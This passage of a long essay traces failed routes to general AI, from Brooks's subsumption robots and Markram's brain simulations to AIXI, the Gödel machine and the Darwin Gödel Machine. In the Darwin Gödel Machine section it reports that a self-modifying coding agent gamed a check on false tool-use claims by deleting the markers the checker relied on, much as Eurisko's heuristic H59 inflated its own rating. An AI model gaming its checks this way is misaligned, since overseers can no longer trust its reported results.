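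Allen spent a few hours moving around a laboratory and a machine room. With only layer 0 running, it sat in an open space until someone approached, and two people could herd it through doorways. It hit nothing, although Brooks admitted that the people moving near it had been careful to go slowly. The third layer was supposed to find open spaces with cameras, but the vision program was unfinished, so the layer used sonar instead.

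### Why there was no central model

In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks blamed much of the difficulty of robotics on the attempt to build a model of the world. A robot with a model has to match inaccurate sensor readings to a model built from earlier inaccurate readings, after moving a distance it has also measured inaccurately. A robot that reacts directly to its sensors avoids most of this. To follow a wall, for example, it can keep three sonar readings within fixed ranges without calculating where the wall is.

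Brooks argued that even Shakey, the standard example of a robot with a world model, worked partly because its builders had arranged its rooms so that only a few kinds of situation could occur, and because its basic actions relied on direct feedback from the sensors. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* he summarized his alternative as "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to look at the right part of it often enough. A robot that stores no description of the world also has little trouble with the frame problem, since it has few facts to update.

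Brooks came to this view in stages. In 1986 he still called map making crucially important. *Intelligence without Representation* (Jordanous, 2020) looks back on Brooks's 1991 paper of the same name, in which he called for removing explicit representations and specially prepared environments from this kind of research.

### From toy cars to a can collector

Brooks describes a series of robots that his group built. Tom and Jerry were toy cars that chased moving objects without hitting them, and each ran on a single chip with 256 logic gates. Squirt, which weighed 50 grams, hid in dark corners. Some minutes after a noise, it came out to look for a new hiding place near where the noise had come from. Its whole program took up 1,300 bytes.

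Genghis, a one-kilogram robot with six legs, walked over rough ground and followed people by their body heat. It had no central record of its position, its posture or what each leg was doing. Its builders made it stand, then made it walk without sensing anything, and then added layers that adjusted its steps to the ground and lifted its feet over obstacles. They never had to change the layers that already worked.

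Herbert, the most ambitious of the early robots, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its modules for finding cans and for moving the arm did not send each other messages. The can finder turned the robot until a can was in front of the arm. When the arm modules detected that the wheels had stopped, they extended the arm. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can.

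This was an elegant way to coordinate behaviour, but it was fragile. There is no record of Herbert retrieving a can from start to finish without a fault. Other engineers found subsumption hard to manage in larger systems. Higher layers were wired into the insides of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could mean redesigning everything above it. Brooks's own list of unsolved problems included getting more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate and building new behaviours automatically.

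One robot, Toto, did use a map. Whenever it found a new landmark, such as a wall or corridor, one of its modules began to stand for that place and formed links to the modules for neighbouring places. Toto found routes by spreading activity through these links from the goal to its current location. It reached Brooks's level 3 without a central store of facts. But it is hard to say that Toto had no representation of the world, because each of those modules stood for a place.

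### Kirsh's objection

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh thought the real dispute was about concepts. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), he wrote that Brooks's position implied that about 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts and runs on control mechanisms that people share with insects. For Kirsh, a creature with a concept can recognise what several things have in common and consider whether other things might have it too. For example, a child with the concept of a dog can recognise one from any angle and also knows that hitting the dog would hurt it, although nobody can see this property.

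Kirsh agreed that perception can control a surprising amount of behaviour. In a jigsaw puzzle, a player can tell by looking whether a piece fits, and a correct move never spoils a later one, so there is no need to plan ahead. But he listed five kinds of activity in which the present scene does not contain enough information:

- predicting what other people will do
- preparing for events that are out of sight or in the future
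- following a recipe or advice that someone has stated in general terms
- solving problems, such as making room in a refrigerator for a new pot
- creative activities such as conversation and music

Making tea combines several of these. A robot like Herbert might manage to pour and stir, but someone first has to work out how many guests there are, whether there are enough cups, and how to stack the tray so that nothing falls off on the way to the parlour.

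Kirsh also pointed out how much the builders contributed. Brooks had replaced the hand-written model of the world with cues and priorities that designers still had to choose by hand. For example, a robot might recognise every door in a building from two corners in the right arrangement, which is much easier than recognising doors in general. But the designer has to find this cue, and it works only as long as the robot stays upright and nobody installs a different kind of door.

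In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks had already answered critics who said his approach could never do some particular task. He wrote that nobody complains that a medical expert system cannot climb mountains, and that it is unfair to dismiss an elephant's intelligence because it does not play chess. He acknowledged that he was also claiming to have found the foundation of all intelligence, but he wanted the same freedom as symbolic AI researchers to work towards it gradually.

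I think this is a good defence of studying insects first, but it does not answer Kirsh's objection. Kirsh argued that more layers of the same kind would not be enough, because if the information a task needs is missing from the scene, better perception cannot supply it. Brooks (1997) echoed Kirsh's title in an article called *From earwigs to humans*, by which time he had moved on to a humanoid robot.

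### Cog

Brooks's group began work on the robot, Cog, in 1993. MIT News (1994) described it as a serious attempt to build a robot with "something approaching general purpose cognitive abilities". Brooks told MIT News that he would know they had succeeded when the graduate students felt bad about switching the robot off. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, a member of the team, expected Cog's abilities to include speech and visually guided handling of objects in *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*. In *Joanna's Cog Page* (1995), Joanna Bryson, who also worked on the project, gave the more modest target of matching the intelligence of a six-month-old child.

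The jump from insects to humans skipped most of the evolutionary sequence Brooks had based his argument on. The new idea was to copy how a child develops. Brooks, Ferrell and colleagues (1998) named four themes: development, social interaction, having a body, and combining several senses and skills. The group thought a robot would need a humanlike body and humanlike experiences to acquire anything like human intelligence.

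Cog had a head, a torso and arms, but no legs. It could move in 21 independent ways, and it had cameras, microphones and sensors for balance, touch and joint position. It learned to follow moving objects with its eyes, keep its gaze steady while its head moved, turn towards sounds and reach for things it saw. It could also turn a crank and play with a Slinky, using simulated nerve circuits that adjusted their rhythm to the feel of the object. In later experiments it poked objects to find out where one ended and the next began.

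These were real results in robotics, and infants have to learn many of the same skills. But the skills remained largely separate, and Cog never learned to talk. Around 2000, *Humanoid Robots*, by Adams, Breazeal and colleagues, described such robots as tools for exploring theories of human intelligence, a more modest goal than general-purpose cognition. Work on Cog ended in 2003, and the robot went to the MIT Museum.

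In a 2001 essay in the journal Nature, Brooks asked why robots and simulated organisms still seemed so much less alive than animals. He suggested that researchers might have a few settings wrong, be using models that were too simple, lack enough computing power, or be missing something fundamental that nobody had yet imagined. He took the last possibility seriously and thought the missing element might be a mathematical idea, but researchers could not look for it until someone had a rough idea of what it was.

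The approach did much better commercially. Brooks founded iRobot in 1990 with Helen Greiner and Colin Angle, who had built Genghis. The company's robotic vacuum cleaner, the Roomba, went on sale in 2002 and has sold tens of millions of units. The first Roombas cleaned a room without a map, by combining simple behaviours such as following walls and turning away from obstacles. In 2015 iRobot introduced a model that built a map, because a robot that keeps track of where it has been can clean more systematically.

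### Markram's ten-year forecast

Markram wanted to reproduce intelligence by copying the brain directly. In July 2009 he told a TED conference in Oxford that a detailed simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years. If the work succeeded, he said, he would send a hologram to talk to the audience. He had led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne since 2005 and was using an IBM supercomputer to simulate small pieces of rat brain.

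A simulation of this kind divides each neuron into hundreds of short segments and solves an equation for each one:

C × dV/dt = I(channels) + I(neighbours) + I(synapses)

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane and dV/dt is how fast it changes. C measures how much charge the membrane has to gain for the voltage to rise by a given amount. The terms on the right are the electric currents flowing into the segment through channels in the membrane, from the segments next to it, and through synapses, the junctions where other neurons make contact. The computer then repeats three steps:

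1. Calculate the currents from the present voltages.
2. Use them to find every voltage a fortieth of a millisecond later.
3. If a neuron has fired, start a current, after a short delay, at each synapse where it contacts another neuron.

Simulating one second of brain activity takes 40,000 rounds of this calculation. The equation contains nothing about thinking, but Markram expected the simulation to behave like the brain it copied if the cells and their connections were accurate enough.

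### The Human Brain Project

In January 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's proposal for one of its two largest research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. The Human Brain Project began that October and eventually involved about 500 scientists.

The Human Brain Project was in trouble within a year. In 2014 its leaders removed research on cognition from the core of the project, and in July neuroscientists published an open letter to the European Commission. They wrote that the project was too narrow and badly run, and threatened to boycott it unless an independent review led to changes. More than 150 people signed at first, and about 800 eventually did. Some signers worked in fields that stood to lose funding, but a mediation committee with no such stake largely agreed with them in 2015. It recommended bringing cognitive research back, changing the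 management and concentrating on tools that other scientists could use. The three-man executive board, which included Markram, was dissolved.

In October 2015 Markram and 81 co-authors published the Blue Brain Project's main result, a digital reconstruction of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. It had about 31,000 neurons of 55 shapes, joined by some 37 million synapses. The team had recorded and traced only a sample of real neurons, from which it generated the rest. The simulated tissue reproduced several laboratory findings that the team had not used to tune it. For example, its neurons fired together or independently depending on the level of calcium around them.

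The simulation was an impressive check of whether thousands of separate measurements fit together, but it was a small step towards a human brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many, and the simulated rat tissue did not see, move or learn anything.

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 after spending €607 million, of which the European Union paid €406 million. It had not simulated a human brain, and by then this was no longer its goal. Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist who took part, told Nature that the project's results were fragmented and did not add up to an understanding of the brain.

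### Why accurate cells were not enough

What a brain knows depends on which neurons are connected and how strongly. The Blue Brain team had not traced these connections in its piece of cortex, so it used an algorithm to form synapses where the branches of neurons came close together, then removed some until the totals matched the measured averages. Matching averages is not enough to reproduce what a brain knows. If someone shuffles the connection strengths in an artificial neural network that recognises photographs, the averages stay the same, but the network no longer recognises anything.

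A simulation could in principle learn the right synaptic strengths, as a child's brain does, but it would need the brain's rules for changing them. Neuroscientists know some of these rules but disagree about how they work together. The 2015 reconstruction left out long-term learning. A simulated brain would also need a body and something to experience, as Brooks had argued.

The third gap was the lack of a test that could show whether a simulation was right. Realistic electrical activity is a weak test because very different circuits can produce it. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron circuit that controls part of a lobster's stomach. Over 400,000 produced a rhythm like the real one, although their synapse strengths varied widely. With 31,000 neurons there are far more ways to get plausible activity from the wrong circuit.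 Behaviour is a stricter test, but a small block of cortex has no behaviour to compare.

Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo in Canada began with a theory of what each part of its model should do and arranged the connections accordingly. Markram had hoped to do without such a theory. The group's 2012 model, Spaun, had 2.5 million greatly simplified neurons and could recognise handwritten digits, remember lists and write its answers with a simulated arm. Spaun did more than the detailed rat cortex because of the theory behind its design, but that theory also limited it to the eight tasks its designers had prepared.

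### What remained, and brain simulation today

Defenders of the Human Brain Project judge it by its tools and medical research. The project produced a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the human brain and supported two computers, SpiNNaker in Manchester and BrainScaleS in Heidelberg, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons. Other researchers can still use its data and software through a service called EBRAINS. Researchers in Marseille built models of individual epilepsy patients' brains to help surgeons find where seizures start, and a French clinical trial began testing them in 2019. These models describe each brain region with a few equations and do not represent individual cells. The defenders can fairly argue that the money was not wasted, but almost none of these results needed a cell-by-cell simulation of the brain.

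The Blue Brain Project closed at the end of 2024, and a non-profit, the Open Brain Institute, took over its models and software. That same year, an international team published a map of all the connections in the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simulation with very simple neurons. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts became active too, and experiments on real flies confirmed many of the simulation's other predictions. The simulation predicted part of an animal's behaviour using real connections and crude neurons, which suggests that Markram's project had put too much detail into its neurons and too little into how they were connected.

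In 2025 a group of American laboratories published a map of the wiring in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which contained about half a billion synapses. They also published recordings of many of its neurons, made while the mouse watched videos. Later that year American and Japanese researchers used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons. They had to estimate most of the connections because nobody has mapped the wiring of a complete mouse brain.

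Even a complete wiring map of a nervous system leaves a lot unknown. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published their wiring in 1986. Four decades later, no simulation reproduces everything the worm does, partly because the map does not show how strong each connection is or how chemical signals change it.

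## AIXI and the Gödel machine: ideal agents defined by mathematics

Markram hoped to get intelligence by copying the brain, without a theory of what intelligence is. Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, colleagues at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, started from theory and defined ideal agents mathematically. Hutter's agent, AIXI, takes the action with the highest expected reward, given everything it has experienced. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code once it has proved that the new code will do better.

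In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argued that unlimited computing power alone would not solve AI. That power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving, because nobody had defined the problem of driving mathematically. He offered AIXI as a definition that covers every such problem.

### Solomonoff's weights

In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out a way to predict data from an unknown source. He treated every computer program as a hypothesis about the source and gave a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simpler hypotheses count for more, but none has a weight of zero.

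Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. One program prints "01" forever, and another prints "01" five times and then only 1s. If the second program is 20 bits longer, its weight is about a million times smaller, so the next symbol is far more likely to be 0 than 1.

This method makes few mistakes. Suppose a predictor always chooses the symbol with more weight behind it. Each time it is wrong, programs holding at least half of the remaining weight were also wrong and are eliminated. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can never fall below the weight of a correct program. If the shortest correct program has 100 bits, the total can halve at most 100 times, so the predictor makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the data continue.

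### The AIXI equation

Hutter extended this idea from predicting to acting. At each step, the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r, which is a number. If it plans m steps beyond the present step t, AIXI chooses its action like this:

aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each "max" and Σ (sum) show what it ranges over, and "argmax" means the action that gives the highest result. The equation is easiest to read from the inside out:

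1. Take one possible future, meaning a sequence of actions, observations and rewards. Find every program q that, when given the actions, outputs exactly what the agent has received so far and then this future.
2. Add up the weights of these programs. The more they weigh, the more likely the future.
3. Multiply by the total reward in that future.
4. Work backwards from the last step. At each step, add up the results for everything the agent might receive, then pick the action with the highest sum.
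5. Carry out the first action, record what happens and repeat the calculation.

For example, an agent has two buttons, A and B, and considers only three programs:

| Program | Length | Weight | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 bits | 1/512 | 0 | 1 |

The agent presses A and receives 1. Program 3 had the largest weight, but it predicted 0, so the agent discards it. The other two have weights in the ratio 4 to 1, so program 1 now has a probability of 80 per cent and program 2 has 20 per cent.

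If the agent has one press left, A gives 1 for certain and B gives 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 on average, so it presses A. If it has two presses left, pressing A twice gives 2. Pressing B first has a 20 per cent chance of revealing that B gives 4, in which case the agent presses B again and gets 8 in total. Otherwise it goes back to A and gets 1. The average is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4, which is more than 2, so the agent tries B. It has no special rule for exploring, and tries B only because it has a second press in which to use what it learns.

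AIXI is general because its hypotheses include every possible program, and so any world a computer could simulate. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) claims on these grounds that AIXI could learn any learnable task. The builders supply only a source of rewards, the planning horizon and a programming language for measuring program length, though the choice of language turned out to matter a great deal.

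### Why nobody can run it

Some programs run forever without producing any output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. Suppose the agent in the example also considers an 8-bit program that has produced nothing after a billion operations. The program might still output a prediction that fits the agent's experience, in which case it would weigh four times as much as program 1. AIXI's exact choice depends on all such programs.

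If a computer keeps running more programs for longer, its answer will eventually settle on AIXI's choice, but nobody can ever tell whether it has settled. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter's first report on AIXI, called this the major drawback.

Hutter therefore also defined a bounded version, AIXI-tl, which considers only programs at most l bits long that use at most t operations per step. Before it acts, AIXI-tl searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps each program that it can prove never overestimates its own future reward. At every step, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action proposed by the one that predicts the highest reward.

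There can be up to 2^l such programs, so each step takes about t × 2^l operations. If l is 1,000, the factor 2^l is about 10³⁰¹. A thousand bits is only 125 bytes, less than a tenth of the size of the program that ran Brooks's robot Squirt. Even if each program needed just one operation and a computer carried out 10¹⁸ operations a second, a single step would take about 10²⁸³ seconds. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The initial search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. AIXI-tl faces the full combinatorial explosion because it has no heuristics.

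AIXI-tl can also miss good programs. If a program acts well but no short proof shows that its predictions are honest, AIXI-tl ignores it.

### An approximation that plays small games

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built a version that runs on an ordinary workstation. They replaced both of AIXI's impossible parts:

- **Prediction.** Instead of all programs, their agent uses small decision trees that predict the next bit of its experience from the most recent bits, at most 96 of them. An efficient algorithm averages over all such trees and gives simpler ones more weight.
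- **Planning.** Instead of examining every possible future, the agent samples some of them, from a few hundred to 25,000 per decision depending on the problem, and looks harder at the promising ones.

The researchers tested it on nine problems without giving it the rules. It sent its actions and received its observations and rewards as strings of bits. In one problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Listening loses the agent 1 point and gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time. Finding the gold earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Other problems included mazes, noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards.

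With enough experience and search, the agent came close to the best possible play on eight of the problems. It did at least as well on them as two other general learning programs. A small maze took 2,500 steps of experience, noughts and crosses took 500,000 and Kuhn poker took five million. The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could see only what was near it or in a straight line. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase them after eating a power pill, when they are worth catching.

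Veness and colleagues also tried replacing the planner with a much simpler one that compared only the first actions. The results barely changed on most problems. The main exception was a harder version of the tiger problem, where average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97. They concluded that most of their problems depended more on accurate prediction than on planning several steps ahead.

This was the first practical agent based directly on AIXI, and it was more general than a program written for one game. But it lost most of AIXI's generality by using small trees instead of all programs. The researchers wrote that it could not realistically cope with images or sound. For each problem, they also chose how much of the past it used and how far ahead it looked. They had to make it try random actions because it did not explore enough when it planned only a short way ahead. In AIXI, useful exploration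 follows from the equation, as it did with the two buttons.

### A bad choice of language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the choice of language determines the weights an agent starts with, called its "prior". This matters little for Solomonoff's predictions. A program can be translated into another language by adding a translator of fixed length, so changing the language adds only a fixed number to the limit on mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

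Their main example starts with any policy a computer can follow, such as "do nothing". A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's action in every situation. They then construct a world that looks ordinary as long as the agent follows the policy, but pays zero forever once the agent breaks it. In a suitably chosen language, the program for this world is very short, so the world gets a very large weight.

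Suppose this world has 100 times the weight of all the ordinary possibilities together, and average reward lies between 0 and 1. If the agent breaks the policy, it gets zero with probability 100/101 and at most 1 with probability 1/101, so its expected reward is less than 0.01. It therefore obeys the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. Experience cannot correct this, because the punishing world and the ordinary ones look the same to an agent that obeys. In the case of the two buttons, a heavily weighted program that predicts disaster after pressing B would stop the agent from ever pressing B and finding out whether the prediction is true.

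This can make AIXI perform worse than chance. If the agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI will also get a third of them right, while tossing a coin would get half.

Leike and Hutter used their results to reassess two claims that AIXI is optimal. The first was that AIXI achieves the highest average reward over all computable worlds, weighted by the prior. This is true only if the agent and the average use the same prior. If the priors differ, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum. The second claim was that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every world and better in some. They proved that this is true of every policy, because there is always some world that rewards it and penalizes the others.

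A sensible builder would not choose such a language. Leike and Hutter call it unnatural, but they know of no successful definition of a natural one. It is also not very different from ordinary languages, since in the example above an ordinary program needs only seven extra bits to run in it. Forcing the agent to explore more would weaken the effect of the prior, but it would also make the agent try actions it expects to be disastrous. So even a design this general depends on someone supplying a good prior.

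### An agent outside its world

In Hutter's model, the agent and the world are two separate machines. They exchange actions, observations and rewards, but neither can read or change the other's memory. A real agent runs on a computer that is part of the world and can break, lose power or be reprogrammed.

AIXI cannot represent this situation fully. All its hypotheses are computable worlds, but AIXI itself is not computable, so none of these worlds can contain a complete AIXI. In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant developed this objection in a series of articles, "Embedded Agency". They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.

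AIXI could still learn that some actions lead to low rewards, but trying them might disable it permanently. Hutter gave the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs flat and then never receives a reward again. He concluded that a robot could not start from scratch and would need some built-in abilities to stay alive, as animals have reflexes, though he added that these might not be simple. The robot's builders would therefore have to supply part of what AIXI was supposed to learn.

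### The Gödel machine

AIXI-tl can never improve its own slow search for proofs, because that part of it is fixed. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a design with no fixed part. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own provability. The machine works like this:

1. It starts with any program for acting in the world, even a poor one, and a second program that searches for proofs.
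2. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its complete code, what is known about the world, and its utility, a formula for how well it is doing.
3. While the first program acts, the second looks for a new piece of code together with a proof that switching to it now will give higher expected utility than carrying on unchanged.
4. When the search succeeds, the machine runs the new code, which may replace anything, including the search for proofs.

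A machine that carries on unchanged keeps searching, so the proof must show that switching now is better than waiting for an even better rewrite. This keeps the machine from switching at the first small gain. It can change its utility formula only if it proves that the change is good according to the present formula. This requirement rules out what happened in Eurisko, where heuristic H59 raised its own rating by crediting itself with other rules' discoveries.

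Some proofs would be easy. Schmidhuber imagines a Gödel machine that starts with AIXI-tl in a world where pressing a lever always brings a reward. A short proof shows that it should abandon AIXI-tl's enormous preparations and start pressing the lever.

Useful proofs about realistic improvements are much harder to find. One reason is that, as Gödel showed, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some good rewrites. Schmidhuber replied that people can't do much either if no proof exists. This reply is weak, because engineers constantly adopt changes they have tested but not proved to be improvements.

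Search time is a bigger obstacle in practice. The machine generates proofs by running small programs, and shorter programs get more time. In a language with ten instructions, a particular program of 50 instructions gets about 10⁻⁵⁰ of the total time. Schmidhuber proved that this search is optimal, but only up to constant factors, which can be this large. The machine could improve the search, but it would first have to use the slow version to find a proof that the change is worthwhile.

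The axioms also have to describe the world well enough to prove whether a change helps. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests to a coding program that uses a language model. The tool will probably be useful, but this depends on the task and on how the model was trained, and nobody can derive the answer from axioms.

### Tests instead of proofs

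The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. It begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an agent from an archive. Agents with high scores and few descendants are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
2. Have this agent read the records of its own test runs, propose an improvement and add it to its own code.
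3. Test the new agent on programming problems.
4. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score is lower.

The archive keeps weak agents because a change that looks useless at first may lead to a better one later. After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The new agents had better editing tools and ways to review their own work.

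Because testing was expensive, each new agent first tried ten problems, and only the more promising ones went on to larger sets. A run on SWE-bench still took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The researchers also ran two ablations. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements in coding could not lead to better changes. In the other, there was no archive, and each agent built on the latest version. The full system beat both. The first comparison is evidence on whether a program that improves itself also becomes better at making improvements, a question Yudkowsky's seed AI had left open. It does not show that the gains grow from one round to the next, which rapid self-improvement would require.

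The machine also never changed two important parts of itself, the language model and the rules for choosing agents and managing the archive. People chose the tests, and a system that relies on tests can exploit them. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked for an agent that would make fewer false claims about having used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program relied on, the same kind of trick that H59 had used.

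Later systems changed some of the fixed parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how well its descendants perform, because an agent that programs well may produce descendants that don't. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

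### Definitions or designs?

This mathematics has arguably not brought a working general system any nearer. AIXI and the Gödel machine get their generality from searches that no computer can finish, so the versions that run rely on other methods. Veness and colleagues used existing, efficient methods for prediction and planning. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a language model trained on code that people wrote, and it drops the proofs that defined the original. Hutter admitted, "We seem to have transferred the AI problem just to a different level." He still considered it progress to have reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions", but most of the earlier designs had already failed on those questions.

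The other view is that AIXI should be judged as a definition. Veness and colleagues compare it to the minimax principle in game theory, which defines the best move in chess although no computer can calculate it from the opening position. Such a definition gives builders something to approximate and lets critics prove that a claim is wrong, as Leike and Hutter did with AIXI's optimality. Their result is useful beyond AIXI because it applies to many other agents that start from a prior. Nobody could have proved anything comparable about OpenCog or seed AI, because their central ideas were never stated precisely enough.

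The second view is convincing but incomplete, because a definition of the best action with unlimited computing gives little guidance on which shortcuts to take when time and memory are limited. Two approximations can both be very far from AIXI while one is much more useful than the other, and the equation does not help a builder work out which one.

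## Why designs that did not work looked as if they would

Hutter knew that nobody could run AIXI. Most other designers had running programs with real results, which made it harder for them to see how far they were from general intelligence. Several mistakes in reasoning made these results look more promising than they were. People inside and outside the field described some of these mistakes early on.

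### Names that promise too much

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), McDermott ridiculed three habits of AI researchers and admitted that he had them himself. One was using "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes the code will do. If a researcher calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, other people may believe that it understands something, and so may the researcher. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's remedy, which is to call the loop G0034 and then try to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

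McDermott also suggested a different name for the General Problem Solver (GPS). C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* quotes his view that the original name had caused "a lot of needless excitement and distraction", and that the program should have been called the Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher. That name fairly describes means-ends analysis, and it would not have led anyone to expect the program to solve everyday problems such as getting a child to nursery school. A textbook chapter, *GPS*, says the builders envisioned a program that could solve any problem "given a suitable description of the problem". The original name leaves out this condition, although people did much of the work by writing those descriptions.

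The same test works on Cyc's assertion that all humans are mortal. With the names replaced, it looks like this:

`(implies (isa ?X G0101) (G0102 ?X))`

If someone replaced "Mortal" with "G0102" throughout the knowledge base, Cyc would draw the same conclusions as before. A reader who sees the word "Mortal" thinks of what people know about death, but Cyc has only the assertions that mention the symbol. Pratt found in 1994 that these did not include the fact that people die without food. Renaming the symbol removes the meaning that the reader was adding, but it does not prove that the program understands nothing, since enough assertions could make G0102 behave much like the idea of mortality.

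### Second versions that nobody has written

McDermott also criticized researchers who list the faults of a program's first version and then behave as if the second version existed. This holds back research, probably because others get little credit for writing a program that seems to exist already. Meanwhile, nobody finds out whether the researchers were right about the faults.

Fixing a program can take a lot of work even after a researcher has explained why it failed, as happened with AM. Lenat blamed AM's lack of progress on its fixed heuristics and, unlike McDermott's researcher, went on to write a successor, Eurisko. This took him six years, and Eurisko still did not find the specialised heuristics that AM had lacked. If Lenat had stopped after explaining the problem, his readers might have thought that only routine programming was left.

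McCarthy's plan for the Advice Taker had a similar gap, because he put off explaining how the program would choose its premises. He chose the premises for the airport example himself, although the example looks like a small sample of what the finished program would do.

### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus took the phrase "first-step fallacy" from Bar-Hillel, the logician who had criticised the Advice Taker. Dreyfus, whom Mitchell quotes, defined it as the claim that AI researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI, so that any improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

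Dreyfus (1965) made an earlier form of the comparison in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, replying to two AI researchers who had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, a person climbing a tree is making progress towards the moon. He also quotes Bar-Hillel's account of machine translation, in which researchers solved many problems in their first year and came to feel that a working system was close. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. Suppose a team solves 90 of 100 problems in the first year, and each of the other ten takes ten years. After that first year the team seems to be 90 per cent finished, but it has done only about 1 per cent of the work.

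If Brooks's argument from evolution was right, a robot insect was already most of the way to human intelligence. His insects worked well, but his humanoid robot, Cog, never learned to talk. Markram likewise treated a working simulation of a small piece of rat cortex as a start on the human brain. He still did not know the brain's wiring or its rules for learning, and simulating more cells of the same kind would not reveal them.

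But some first steps do lead to the goal. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, pointed out that nobody should judge the Wright brothers' aeroplane by the twelve seconds it stayed in the air. Early success alone doesn't show whether a design can reach the goal. To find out, we need to know what obstacles remain and why the same method should overcome them.

### What introspection leaves out

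Yudkowsky's *Dreams of AI Design*, on the website Read the Sequences, argues that people think they know how minds work because they have one. But the brain does nearly all its work unconsciously, and people don't notice when they are relying on it. Aristotle, for example, believed that the brain cools the blood and that this makes humans calm and contemplative. On this theory, someone could design an AI by cooling a computer. The only way to predict what that computer would do is to imagine being contemplative, which uses a human brain to supply what the design was supposed to explain.

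A real explanation replaces a mental word, such as "suspects", with something a machine can compute. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a homeowner hears that their burglar alarm has gone off and suspects a burglary, then learns that there was a small earthquake and drops the suspicion. A program can calculate this change in probability without anything like a feeling of suspicion. Suppose that burglaries and earthquakes are independent, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on a given day, and the alarm always goes off when either happens and never otherwise. The chance of a burglary is about 50 per cent after the alarm, then falls back to 0.1 per cent after the news of the earthquake, because the earthquake fully accounts for the alarm.

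Yudkowsky especially criticized designs made of boxes with meaningful labels and arrows between them. His own seed AI had much the same weakness. Its fourth level "combines concepts into something new", which sounds like an explanation because readers can combine concepts themselves without noticing how they do it.

GPS depended on introspection more directly, since its builders modelled it on what students said while solving problems. Dreyfus examined a similar record of a chess player thinking aloud. It begins, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and the player works through possible moves only after that. The record does not show how the player came to notice that piece. Newell and Simon assumed that people search without being aware of it. Dreyfus asked why a player with a fast unconscious search would switch at that point to slowly counting out moves.

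Dreyfus found the same gap in GPS's planning method, which ignored unimportant details of a logic problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon had sorted the twelve rules of logic into eight "essential" and four "inessential" ones before they wrote the planning program. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that required insight.

### The case against digital computers

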